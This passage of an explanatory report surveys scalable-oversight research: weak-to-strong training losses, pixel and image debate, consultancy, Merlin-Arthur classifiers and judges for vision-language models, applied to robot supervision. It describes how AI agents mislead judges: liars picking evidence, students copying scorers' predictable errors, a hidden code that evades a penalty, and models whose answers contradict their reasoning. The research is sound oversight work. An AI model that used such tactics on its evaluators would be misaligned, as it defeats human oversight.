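To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. For a question with two possible answers, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the probability that the student gives to "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the weak supervisor gives to it. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer turned into a firm 1 or 0, depending on whether $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$. The term weighted by $1-\alpha$ pulls the student towards the supervisor's label, and the term weighted by $\alpha$ pushes it further towards the answer it already favours.

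Suppose the supervisor gives a grip a 70 per cent chance of being safe and the student gives it 20 per cent. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 70 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and $t$ at 0.5, the student's estimate is below the threshold and counts as 0, so the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5 per cent, and the student's estimate barely moves. Burns and colleagues started $\alpha$ at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the students could first learn the task from the labels.

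The method worked best where the gap between the models was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it would presumably also reinforce a student's confident errors. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Their analysis of cross-entropy suggests that more confident predictions can help a student outperform its teacher.

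The threshold $t$ makes the method hard to apply to movement, because it is set by balancing classes of answers, and a robot that outputs forces or joint positions has no such classes. Burns and colleagues reset $t$ for every batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes". Without such balancing, a student could satisfy the confidence term by giving the same answer to everything. Balancing made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only when there are few classes.

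There are two possible ways around this. The first is to apply the confidence loss to a reward model that compares two grips, instead of to the robot. The reward model has only two answers, and the trainers could balance them by randomising which grip comes first. The second is to multiply the supervisor's and the student's probabilities to get the target, which needs no balancing. Burns and colleagues tried this and thought it might suit more complex outputs. On two language tasks it beat ordinary training but did much worse than their main method. For a continuous quantity such as force, multiplying two bell curves gives a target between the two estimates, closer to the more confident one. If the supervisor's estimate is 12 newtons with a standard deviation of 2 and the student's is 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the target is 10.4.

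A later method discards doubtful labels instead. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels it rated most trustworthy. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the kept labels did about as well as or better than students trained on correct labels in six of eight teacher-student pairings. The method needs some correctly labelled data from a similar task and access to the teacher's activations, so it can't be used when the teacher is a human scorer.

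### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error in a supervisor's labels affects how much a student can improve on them. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce anything the supervisor did. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Trained on these, the student did substantially better than its labels.

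They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student's accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the flips, because the student removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

Another experiment, on several language datasets, compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places, such as on the longest questions or on those where a strong model was least confident. PGR varied widely across the sets. Students learned the errors on long questions very quickly, since length is easy to detect, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

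In their most extreme test of imitation, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question giving the weak supervisor's opinion of the answer, so the student could reproduce the label just by reading it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. Copying had become the easiest way to fit the labels, even though the students had lost none of their knowledge of the subject.

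A robot may be in a similar position if it can see what misleads its scorer. A scorer who watches through one camera will make errors that depend on the viewing angle, and a robot that sees the same image could learn to predict them. Pretraining on human demonstrations might make this worse by teaching the robot which movements people tend to like. Varying the cameras and scorers would make the errors harder to predict, provided the robot cannot tell which scorer or camera produced each label.

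### What the robot must already represent

Even if the supervisor's errors are unpredictable, the robot must represent the property the supervisor is trying to label, which takes more than the right sensors. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the right answers from a language model's activations. It averaged 72 per cent, or 78 per cent if the model had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Despite their errors, the weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to predict from the model's activations. Trainers could run the same test on a robot, using a modest number of grips whose firmness they had measured.

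Language models may have an advantage here, because their training text contains many human explanations of the tasks. Burns and colleagues expect that abilities a model has never seen demonstrated will be harder to bring out, although they obtained gains from image models pretrained without labels. A robot may learn much of what it knows about friction or balance without demonstrations, by predicting sensor readings or by trial and error.

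None of these conditions requires language. The theorems apply to functions that turn one set of numbers into another, so the inputs and outputs could be camera images and grip forces instead of sentences and answers.

### Single predictions and sequences of actions

Most of the theorems cover only single predictions. Charikar and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Li and Cai study regression, in which the student predicts a number such as a force. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the misfit result to two-class classification, and Xu and colleagues prove a version that does not need a convex set of functions. Oh and colleagues cover only classification. Zhang and colleagues treat each chess move as a separate choice.

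Suppose each of the 832 control steps in folding a box has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of ruining the fold. The robot then succeeds about 19 per cent of the time. Halving the error per step raises this to about 43 per cent, so even a small gain over the supervisor could be valuable. But the theorems are about the student's error on the kinds of situation the teacher labelled. A robot's actions affect which situations it faces next, so a student that moves differently from its teacher will get into other situations, where its error could be larger.

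Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, prove a result about sequences of actions, using language models that act in text-based simulations of shopping, science experiments and household tasks. A weak model attempts each task several times. The strong model is then trained on pairs of attempts that start alike and diverge, and learns to prefer the continuation that scored higher. The theorem gives conditions under which the strong model can outperform one trained on expert demonstrations. However, the simulation scores the attempts, not the weak model, so the theorem does not cover a scorer that misjudges them.

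## Experiments: persuading a judge with evidence and no words

An agent that can only point at evidence cannot make false statements about it, but a dishonest agent can still mislead the judge by choosing what to point at. In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues measured how often this works. Two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed. They named a digit at the start, and after that they could only reveal pixels.

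### The pixel debate of 2018

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small image-recognition network, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the handwriting. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. They then froze the judge, so it learned nothing from the debates.

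In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both saw the whole image. They named their digits and then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in a harder version. The judge then picked the more likely of the two named digits, and the player who had named it won.

Both players chose their moves with a search program rather than a trained network. Before every move, the program tried 10,000 ways the debate could continue and checked how the judge would score each one. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and winning any of them counted as a win for that picture. The experiment therefore tested whether the honest player wins when both sides play almost perfectly, not whether training would make agents honest.

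The honest player beat every lie for 88.9 per cent of the pictures with six pixels and for 85.2 per cent with four. These figures are hard to compare with the judge's accuracy on random pixels. The judge had an easier choice in a debate, between two digits instead of ten, but the honest player had to beat nine different lies. The experiment also had no consultant, so it could not separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of having somebody pick informative pixels.

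Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the players could reveal only pixels of the handwriting. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a black background pixel where the 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Debaters arguing about a robot's grip on a glass would have the same trouble if they could show the judge only the points where the fingers touch it, because they would have to show a gap to prove that a finger is not touching.

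### Why the liar has to commit

Irving and colleagues use the term "precommitment" for naming the digit in advance. They also ran the game without it, so the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit out of the ten. The honest player then won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

If the picture shows a 7 and the liar has committed to a 1, the honest player can refute the lie by revealing the far end of the top bar, which a 1 does not have. A liar that has not committed can respond by revealing pixels that would also fit a 3, so the honest player has to rule out nine digits with only two or three pixels of its own. When the liar did not have to commit and the honest player moved first, with four pixels revealed in total, the honest player won 51 per cent of the time, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

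Making the liar commit to an answer in advance serves the same purpose as the rule that a debater who proposes a holiday in Alaska can't switch to Hawaii halfway through the debate. A critic that is allowed to tell a robot only that "something is wrong with this grip" has much the same freedom as a liar who hasn't committed to an answer, because it can move on to a new complaint whenever the robot answers the last one. If the critic has to make a specific prediction, such as that the glass will slip out on the thumb's side, that prediction can turn out to be false.

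### Debate compared with consultancy

The blog post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version of the experiment that added a consultant, which the earlier version lacked. The agents could reveal four of the 36 cells in each picture. The pictures showed MNIST digits, items of clothing, or small colour photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. Each of the three collections also had a "whitened" version, with simple differences between the classes removed so that a linear classifier could do no better than guess.

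The consultant picks a class and the four cells that make the judge most confident in that class. In the debate, the first agent also picks a class, but an opponent chooses two of the four cells to make the judge doubt that class. The opponent need not name a class of its own. The first agent is free to pick any class, right or wrong, and picks the one that would hold up best against the strongest possible attack. The main measure is how often that class is correct, because after training people would use the agent's answer, not the judge's.

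The table compares the two methods in per cent, using a judge that the author trained on random cells and then froze. The "random cells" column gives the judge's accuracy on a single random set of four cells, and the "average" column gives its accuracy after averaging its predictions over every possible set of four. The debate results are for the version in which the agents take turns revealing single cells.

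| Pictures | Random cells | Average | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Debate beat consultancy on all six, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across both versions of debate. An earlier post with the same set-up, *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate*, presented the result for plain digits as support for the method.

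The "average" column makes this less impressive. Averaging involves no opponent and no clever choice of evidence, yet it does about as well as debate on digits and clothing, and better on photographs. So the opponent may only be undoing the harm the consultant does, rather than helping the judge see anything new.

That harm comes from the consultant's freedom to search. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, and for nearly every picture, a few of them happen to make a wrong class look very convincing to this judge. A consultant that checks them all will find those few. In a debate, the judge also sees the two cells that most weaken the case for the wrong class, and a class that looked convincing only by chance seldom still does after that.

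To test this explanation, the author varied how hard the agents searched by using quantilizers, which choose at random among their best few options instead of always taking the best one. The more options a quantilizer includes, the weaker it is. As the consultant grew stronger, its answers got worse, by 3.1 points on plain digits and by as much as 22.8 on whitened ones, while debate stayed roughly level. With each method at its own best strength, debate led by less than 3 points on every collection, and by less than 1 point on four of them.

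The author concludes that the opponent acted mainly as a regulariser, something that stops a system from exploiting accidental features of its training signal. This is useful, but the complexity argument relies on a different mechanism, in which the opponent lets a judge settle questions it could not otherwise settle.

Averaging did well partly because a random piece of a digit usually gives some information about the digit. The author notes that random lines from a book would rarely contain the answer to a given question about it. A robot's camera images could be like either case. Almost any frame of a robot folding a box shows roughly how the folding is going. But the water under a thumb may be visible in only a few frames, and a judge looking at random frames will probably miss it.

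### Judges that learn the game

A judge trained on random pixels is easy to fool because its training didn't prepare it for pixels that somebody chose. Other judges were therefore trained during the game. After each round, the judge's weights were updated using the true class, and the agents then looked for the best way to persuade the updated judge.

Debate's advantage disappeared. On plain digits, with a judge that knew which class the agent was claiming, the consultant chose the right class 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent for the best version of debate. On whitened clothing, the best version of debate led by 0.8 points. On photographs, in a separate run with a smaller search, it led by about one point, which the author estimates was not statistically significant. Debate did clearly worse when the agents took turns revealing single cells than when each revealed two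 at once, and the author found no clear explanation.

The comparison may put debate at a slight disadvantage. Every method could try 1,296 combinations of cells per picture. The consultant used them all to choose its own evidence, whereas in debate they covered the first debater's 36 possible pairs and the opponent's 36 replies to each. Still, the result fits the idea that the opponent mainly protects a naive judge, since a judge that has learned how a one-sided adviser behaves needs less protection.

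These judges mostly learned to believe the agent's claim and to mark it down when the cells contradicted it. This kept the agent fairly honest, but it depended on telling the judge the right answer after every round. Irving and colleagues had decided against training the judge and the agents together because debate is meant to work where nobody knows the right answer, and a test that supplies the answer leaves out that problem. The later author accepts that the set-up is unrealistic, and used it to test whether debate works for the reason the theory gives.

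Committing to an answer also had a drawback. In one version, the opponent had to name its class before revealing any cells, and could name the same class as the first agent. When the first agent was plainly right, the opponent's best option was to agree, and then neither agent had any reason to reveal useful cells. The accuracy of judges that saw only the cells fell to about 58 per cent on plain digits, no better than with random cells, although the first agent still chose the right digit about 90 per cent of the time. Letting the opponent name its class after all the cells were visible fixed most of this. The problem could not arise in the 2018 experiment, because the liar always had to defend a false digit.

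Another of the author's designs failed completely. The judge only had to say whether the agent's claim was correct, and its training seemed to go well, but the agents ended up choosing the right class about 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The method worked only once the judge had to assign a probability to each of the ten classes. That is possible with a short list of answers, but a robot does not choose its movements from such a list, and the author considers it an open question how to train a judge when there are too many possible answers. One suggestion is to ask the judge how likely each debater's answer is to be right. For a robot, this would mean comparing two proposed movements, as people did with the backflip clips.

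In the last experiment, each agent could attach a symbol (0 or 1) to every cell it revealed. The symbols had no meaning at first, so the agents and judge would have had to invent one. The agents mostly used them to repeat the claim that the judge already knew, and accuracy changed by at most about one point.

The author distinguishes judges who lack evidence from judges who can't work out what the evidence means. A judge with unlimited computing power that saw four cells could construct every argument about them itself, so hearing arguments would add nothing. Arguments are useful to a judge who has the evidence but can't draw the conclusion. The pixel experiments all limit the evidence, so they do not show whether debate would help somebody who can't interpret a robot's force readings. They also don't rule out that larger judges could make better use of an opponent, because the networks were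 tiny and, on photographs, even a classifier that saw the whole picture was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

### Classifiers that must show their evidence

When the judge and the agent learn together, they can develop a private code, in which the revealed evidence signals the answer without supporting it. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use an opponent to prevent this and prove how well it works.

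Their example is a set of pictures of boats and islands, each containing both sea and sky. An agent helping the judge could always reveal a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island. The judge would soon be right every time without ever seeing a boat, and inspecting the patches would reveal nothing about how the system recognises boats.

The remedy is a three-player game named after a type of proof in complexity theory. Merlin selects part of the picture to help Arthur, the judge, name the right class. Morgana selects part of the same picture to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur does not know which of them made the selection and may answer "don't know". If Arthur takes sky to mean an island, Morgana can reveal the sky above a boat. Arthur has to stop trusting sea and sky, so Merlin has to find something that only boats have.

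Two measurable error rates determine the guarantee. Let $\epsilon_c$ be how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selections, and $\epsilon_s$ how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one, each taken for the class where it is worse. The precision of a selection is the share of all pictures containing that same feature that belong to the right class. If both classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's selections is at least

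$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + k\,\epsilon_s}, \qquad k = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how good Morgana is at finding features compared with Merlin, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. With both error rates at 5 per cent and $k = 1$, the precision is at least 90 per cent. With $k = 6$, the guarantee drops to 71 per cent.

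An odd collection of pictures shows why clustering matters. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and a seventh with six pieces of fruit. The second class is the same with fish and fruit swapped. If Merlin reveals a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, Arthur will be right about six pictures in seven. Yet each particular fish appears once in each class, so Arthur learns nothing about the class from seeing it. Morgana can exploit this code only in the two crowded pictures, which is too rare to stop Merlin and Arthur from using it. In this collection, $\kappa$ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues have no practical way to check that $\kappa$ is small in a real collection of images, though they conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large $\kappa$.

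The tests used pairs of MNIST digits, such as 2 and 4. The guaranteed precision always stayed below the measured precision, as it should. The two were close when Merlin could reveal many pixels, but the guarantee was much too low when Merlin could reveal only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the judge sees very little, as in the pixel debate.

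Another test used census records instead of pictures, and trained the system to accept only men. Wäldchen and colleagues penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin got round the penalty with a code, revealing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to revealing sex openly under a moderate penalty. Under a heavier penalty the discrimination no longer showed, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, close to chance, so the system had stopped discriminating.

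In a prover-verifier game, a prover has to convince a weaker verifier. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss earlier work by Anil and colleagues, who found conditions under which training the players leads to perfect play, where honest provers always succeed and dishonest ones never do. This assumes that perfect play exists, which it may not if the prover can reveal only a small part of a picture. Wäldchen and colleagues allow for imperfect players, but need Morgana to be about as capable as Merlin. They also give counterexamples showing that the debate game of Irving and colleagues would not straightforwardly provide a similar guarantee.

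A system of this kind could make a robot's vision easier to supervise. If Arthur had to decide from part of a camera image whether a glass was wet, a supervisor could check that the system relied on droplets rather than, say, the lighting where the wet glasses stand. But the guarantee covers only how well the evidence predicts the class in the data. If all the wet glasses in the training pictures stood near the sink, a patch of sink would count as strong evidence. Arthur also needs correct training labels, so the method does not help when the supervisor can't tell which grips are safe.

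### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts by example

A judge needs less protection from an agent if the judge learns what the agent knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used chess to test whether people can learn from a superhuman player that cannot explain itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not already have, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

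They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. They kept a concept only if it was new, meaning poorly represented in human games, and teachable. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another network on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions.

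The study with the grandmasters had three phases. In the first, the players solved positions without help. In the second, they studied more positions along with the moves AlphaZero would have played. In the third, they solved new positions based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 positions, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). All four players did better in the third phase than in the first.

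This is good evidence that a person can learn part of a superhuman skill from examples alone, but it is less clear how large a part. Only four players took part, and no comparison group practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task or to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues also discarded the concepts that another network could not learn, and those may have included much of what makes AlphaZero strong.

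In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately they could detect familiar human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the activations of another network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached 85 per cent in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strength. This is a reason to expect that people would be unable to learn much of what the deeper layers represent, but it does not prove it, since the concepts Schut and colleagues were looking for were also ones that people did not yet have.

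When an AI teaches by example, there is no opponent to point out that the examples are misleading. If AlphaZero had been trained to mislead, it could have chosen positions that taught the grandmasters a false rule, much as the consultant chose misleading cells. The grandmasters were also unusually well prepared to learn from examples, because they could follow each line of play in their heads and see why it was good. Most people who watch a robot shift its grip cannot work out what would have happened if it had kept the old one.

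### From still images to movement

When OpenAI introduced debate in 2018, it gave an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots as one example of behaviour that people would find hard to judge. None of the later experiments using evidence without words has involved a robot or any movement other than chess moves.

The pixel debate could be adapted to movement without much difficulty. Two agents would watch a complete recording of a robot gripping a glass and take turns showing the judge single frames or force readings, one arguing that the grip was secure and the other that it was not. The experimenters would pull on the glass afterwards to find out which side was right. This would test whether a judge can evaluate a movement from evidence the two sides picked.

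An opponent might help more with video than it did with still images. Folding a box takes 832 control steps. With one frame per step, a consultant could choose four frames in almost 20 billion ways, compared with 58,905 ways to choose four cells from a picture, so it would have many more chances to find a selection that makes a clumsy fold look neat. Looking at random frames would again be a simple alternative to debate, and experimenters would have to test it to find out whether the opponent adds anything more.

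To compare two grips, the agents would need recordings of both, and the judge would have to learn what a video frame or a force reading implies about the next half-second. The judge in the digit experiment learned to interpret its evidence from thousands of labelled pictures. If a grip is better than any the judge has seen, the labels would have to come from physical tests, at least until agents can explain the evidence in a form the judge understands. Words are one such form, and other experiments have added them to the pictures.

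## Experiments: debaters who describe an image to a judge who cannot see it

Words let debaters explain what evidence means, but also let them lie about it. In 2018, alongside the wordless pixel debate, Irving and colleagues designed a game for human players that shows how a judge might catch such lies.

### One pixel and plenty of words

Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater is randomly assigned to argue that it shows a cat and the other that it shows a dog, so one of them has to lie. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each may reveal only one pixel of the photograph during the debate.

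A single pixel gives the judge almost no information about the animal in the image, but the threat of revealing one makes claims about pixels credible. Suppose the honest debater claims that a certain pixel is green. If the claim were false, the opponent could reveal the pixel and win, so if the opponent does not reveal it, the judge can assume the claim is true. The same reasoning applies to every other claim about a pixel's colour, even though the debaters can reveal only one pixel.

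In an example from Irving and colleagues, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't deny the colour, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals to the judge.

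Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They found lying extremely difficult, and the honest player usually won. They left a formal test for later, so there is no success rate to compare with other methods. The example shows how a long argument can rest on very little evidence if the judge knows enough about the world to follow it, such as what grass looks like.

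### A judge that cannot look

In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) ran a larger experiment with AI models, in which the judge could not see any of the picture. The debaters were four vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Each had about seven billion weights, and the judge was a text-only model with 32 billion weights.

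The questions came from three benchmarks. MME has yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows, MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about visual material, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. One typical question is whether the blue umbrella in a picture is under the black one.

Two models debated a question only if they had answered it differently, and each defended its own answer. Both described the picture to the judge and then argued for two rounds. In the consultancy condition, one model defended its answer while the judge questioned it.

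The table gives percentage accuracy on the disputed questions. The "alone" row shows how often each model's own answer was right, and the other two rows show how often the judge was right after hearing from that model.

| Condition | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30.7 | 37.7 | 45.2 | 55.0 |
| Consultancy | 46.5 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| Debate | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 60.5 |

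The weakest model's jump from 30.7 to 59.3 is limited evidence for debate, because its opponents were all better than it was and a judge could have gained a lot just by siding with them. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL, is a harder test. A judge that always believed it would have been right 55.0 per cent of the time, and debate reached 60.5. But consultancy with the same model reached 59.9, so having an opponent added only 0.6 points. The judge also received two descriptions of the picture in a debate and only one in consultancy, which may account for some of debate's lead.

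The opponent made more difference when the model was unreliable. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than it was right, whereas in debate the models won about as often as they were right. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from being misled, much as it did in the wordless experiments.

This judge was weak only in that it could not see. It was more than four times the size of the debaters and had been trained on the output of a strong reasoning model. It improved on Qwen2.5-VL's answers just by questioning it. Adhikari and Lapata found debate especially useful on MMMU, which requires a lot of reasoning and where all four debaters did badly. This is probably because the judge did much of the reasoning about what the debaters saw. On MME, however, results got worse when the weakest and strongest models debated each other, presumably because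 the judge sometimes believed the weaker one.

Unlike a judge who cannot see the image, a person supervising a robot can usually see the glass and the robot's fingers, but doesn't know which grip will hold.

### Descriptions that nobody checks

The judge could not compare a description with the picture. The preprint of Adhikari and Lapata's paper gives the judge's instructions, which were to list each debater's premises and score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. A premise was acceptable if it made sense and did not contradict the debater's other premises, and credible if it gave plenty of detail. The judge then checked whether the best premises agreed with the description given by the debater who made them.

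These rules catch a debater that contradicts itself, but not one that misreads the picture and sticks to its mistake. If one debater always says the blue umbrella is on top and the other always says it is underneath, the judge can only go by which account sounds better. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that are not there, and suggest that future judges might see part of the picture. Even the one-pixel rule from the cat-or-dog game would give a debater some way to expose a false description.

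The judge also never heard about mistakes that both debaters made. For example, two robots that had learned from the same demonstrations to hold a glass too loosely would agree about the grip, so they would not debate it.

Still, the judge's verdicts were useful for training models that, unlike the judge, could see the images. Adhikari and Lapata extracted the reasoning behind the verdicts and trained four vision-language models on it, two of which had not taken part in the debates. They tested each model on a benchmark left out of its training. Overall accuracy rose by 4.2 to 7.8 percentage points, and even Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the debaters, improved from 73.0 to 77.2 per cent.

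Much of this gain did not require an opponent. LLaVA-OneVision gained 7.8 points from debate and 6.8 from consultancy, although the consultancy verdicts were less accurate. This suggests the models benefited partly from practice in reasoning step by step, whether or not each verdict was right. LLaVA-1.5, the weakest of the four, was the exception, gaining 6.3 points from debate but losing 5.6 from consultancy.

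### Judges that can see the picture

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the judge see the images in one of their nine tasks, a two-option version of MMMU. Gemini 1.5 Pro was their only model that could process images, so it had to be both judge and debater. The judge did worst with a consultant. The difference between debate and answering without help was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). These results are weak evidence about supervision, because the judge was as capable as the debaters and saw the same images.

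Their reading tasks are closer to the cat-or-dog game. The debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read, and a program checked whether each quotation was genuine. All but the weakest judge were more accurate with a debate than with neither the debate nor the article. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues also point to a similar earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The confirmed quotations may therefore have helped these judges more than the arguments did, and the blind judge had no confirmed evidence.

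A judge that can see the image may still make little use of it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, first with the image and then without it. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 66.5 per cent of the time with the image and 65.5 per cent without it. For all six models they tested this way, on two benchmarks, the image added less than five percentage points.

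The models tended to prefer whichever answer gave more information. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One was correct that the picture does not show the name, and the other included an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, even though the same model recognised that the name could not be determined when it was asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge first correct both answers against the picture, and then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved performance by up to 9.8 per cent. A judge instructed to reward detail, as Adhikari and Lapata's was, could be especially prone to this mistake.

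### Debaters who mark the picture

In *Debate with Images* (ICML 2026), Fang, Hou and colleagues required debaters to tie their arguments to visible evidence. Debaters could draw boxes on the picture, enlarge part of it, outline objects or estimate how far away things were. The judge saw the original picture and every marked version along with the arguments.

The debates were about whether another model had been deceptive, meaning that its answer misrepresented what its reasoning showed it had seen. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,013 situations that might lead a model to do this. In one, a user asks for advertising copy for a beach, and the photograph shows that the beach is polluted. A deceptive model mentions the pollution in its reasoning but praises the beach in its answer. Experts labelled the models' responses, and the main test used 582 of the cases.

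The next table compares a single model acting as judge, a debate in words alone and a debate with marked pictures. Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the experts' labels, followed by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Model | Single judge | Debate in words | Debate with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 0.30 | 73.5 / 0.43 | 76.0 / 0.46 |
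| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 0.48 | 79.9 / 0.46 | 82.2 / 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1 / 0.41 | 74.5 / 0.42 | 80.0 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6 / 0.35 | 72.0 / 0.43 | 77.3 / 0.49 |

Marking the picture improved on debate in words alone by 2.3 to 5.5 percentage points. Independent human raters matched the experts' labels 85 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, so the best debates came fairly close to human accuracy. The case for debate is weakest with Gemini, where a majority vote among three models reached a kappa of 0.52 without any debate, the same as debate with marks. On a separate safety benchmark where the pictures mattered less, marks raised accuracy for two models and lowered it for the other two.

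Fang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for returning to the picture. When debaters only respond to one another's words, they lose some information about the image in each round. Let $x$ be the picture, $D_n$ the debate after $n$ rounds and $D_n^{\text{text}}$ the same debate in words alone. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(x; D_n) \ge I(x; D_n^{\text{text}}) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-k}\, I(x; E_k \mid D_{k-1})$$

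where $E_k$ is the visual evidence shown in round $k$ and $\gamma$ is the share of information that survives each round. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, evidence shown two rounds before the end still contributes 64 per cent of what it originally added.

This argument applies to a judge who depends on the debaters for information about the picture. The judge in the experiment had the whole picture from the start, so the marks could not give it new information. They more likely helped by directing its attention to details it would have missed. Enlarging part of the picture was the most useful single operation for both models that Fang and colleagues tested in this way. Having more tools did not always help. Qwen's accuracy was 68.4 per cent with all of them available and 73.3 per cent when it could only enlarge.

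A box around a region proves that the region looks a certain way, but not that the debater has interpreted it correctly. A liar could box a cat's eye and still call it grass. But the box makes the claim specific enough for an opponent to attack. Fang and colleagues found that debate worked best with equal numbers of debaters on each side. When more debaters argued that a response was deceptive, the judge caught more deception but also made more false accusations.

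The judge could read both the suspect model's answer and its reasoning, so part of its task was to compare two texts. A robot that turns camera images directly into movements leaves no written record of what it detected.

### The critic's first message

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at which part of a debate helps the judge, using programming problems and grid puzzles. Their judges could see both the problem and the proposed solution. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's opening message accounted for the whole gain over consultancy, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions, which they did 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Removing the later replies changed 1 to 6 per cent of verdicts and made no measurable difference to the quality of the judging. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found no significant effect from cutting debates from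 three rounds to one.

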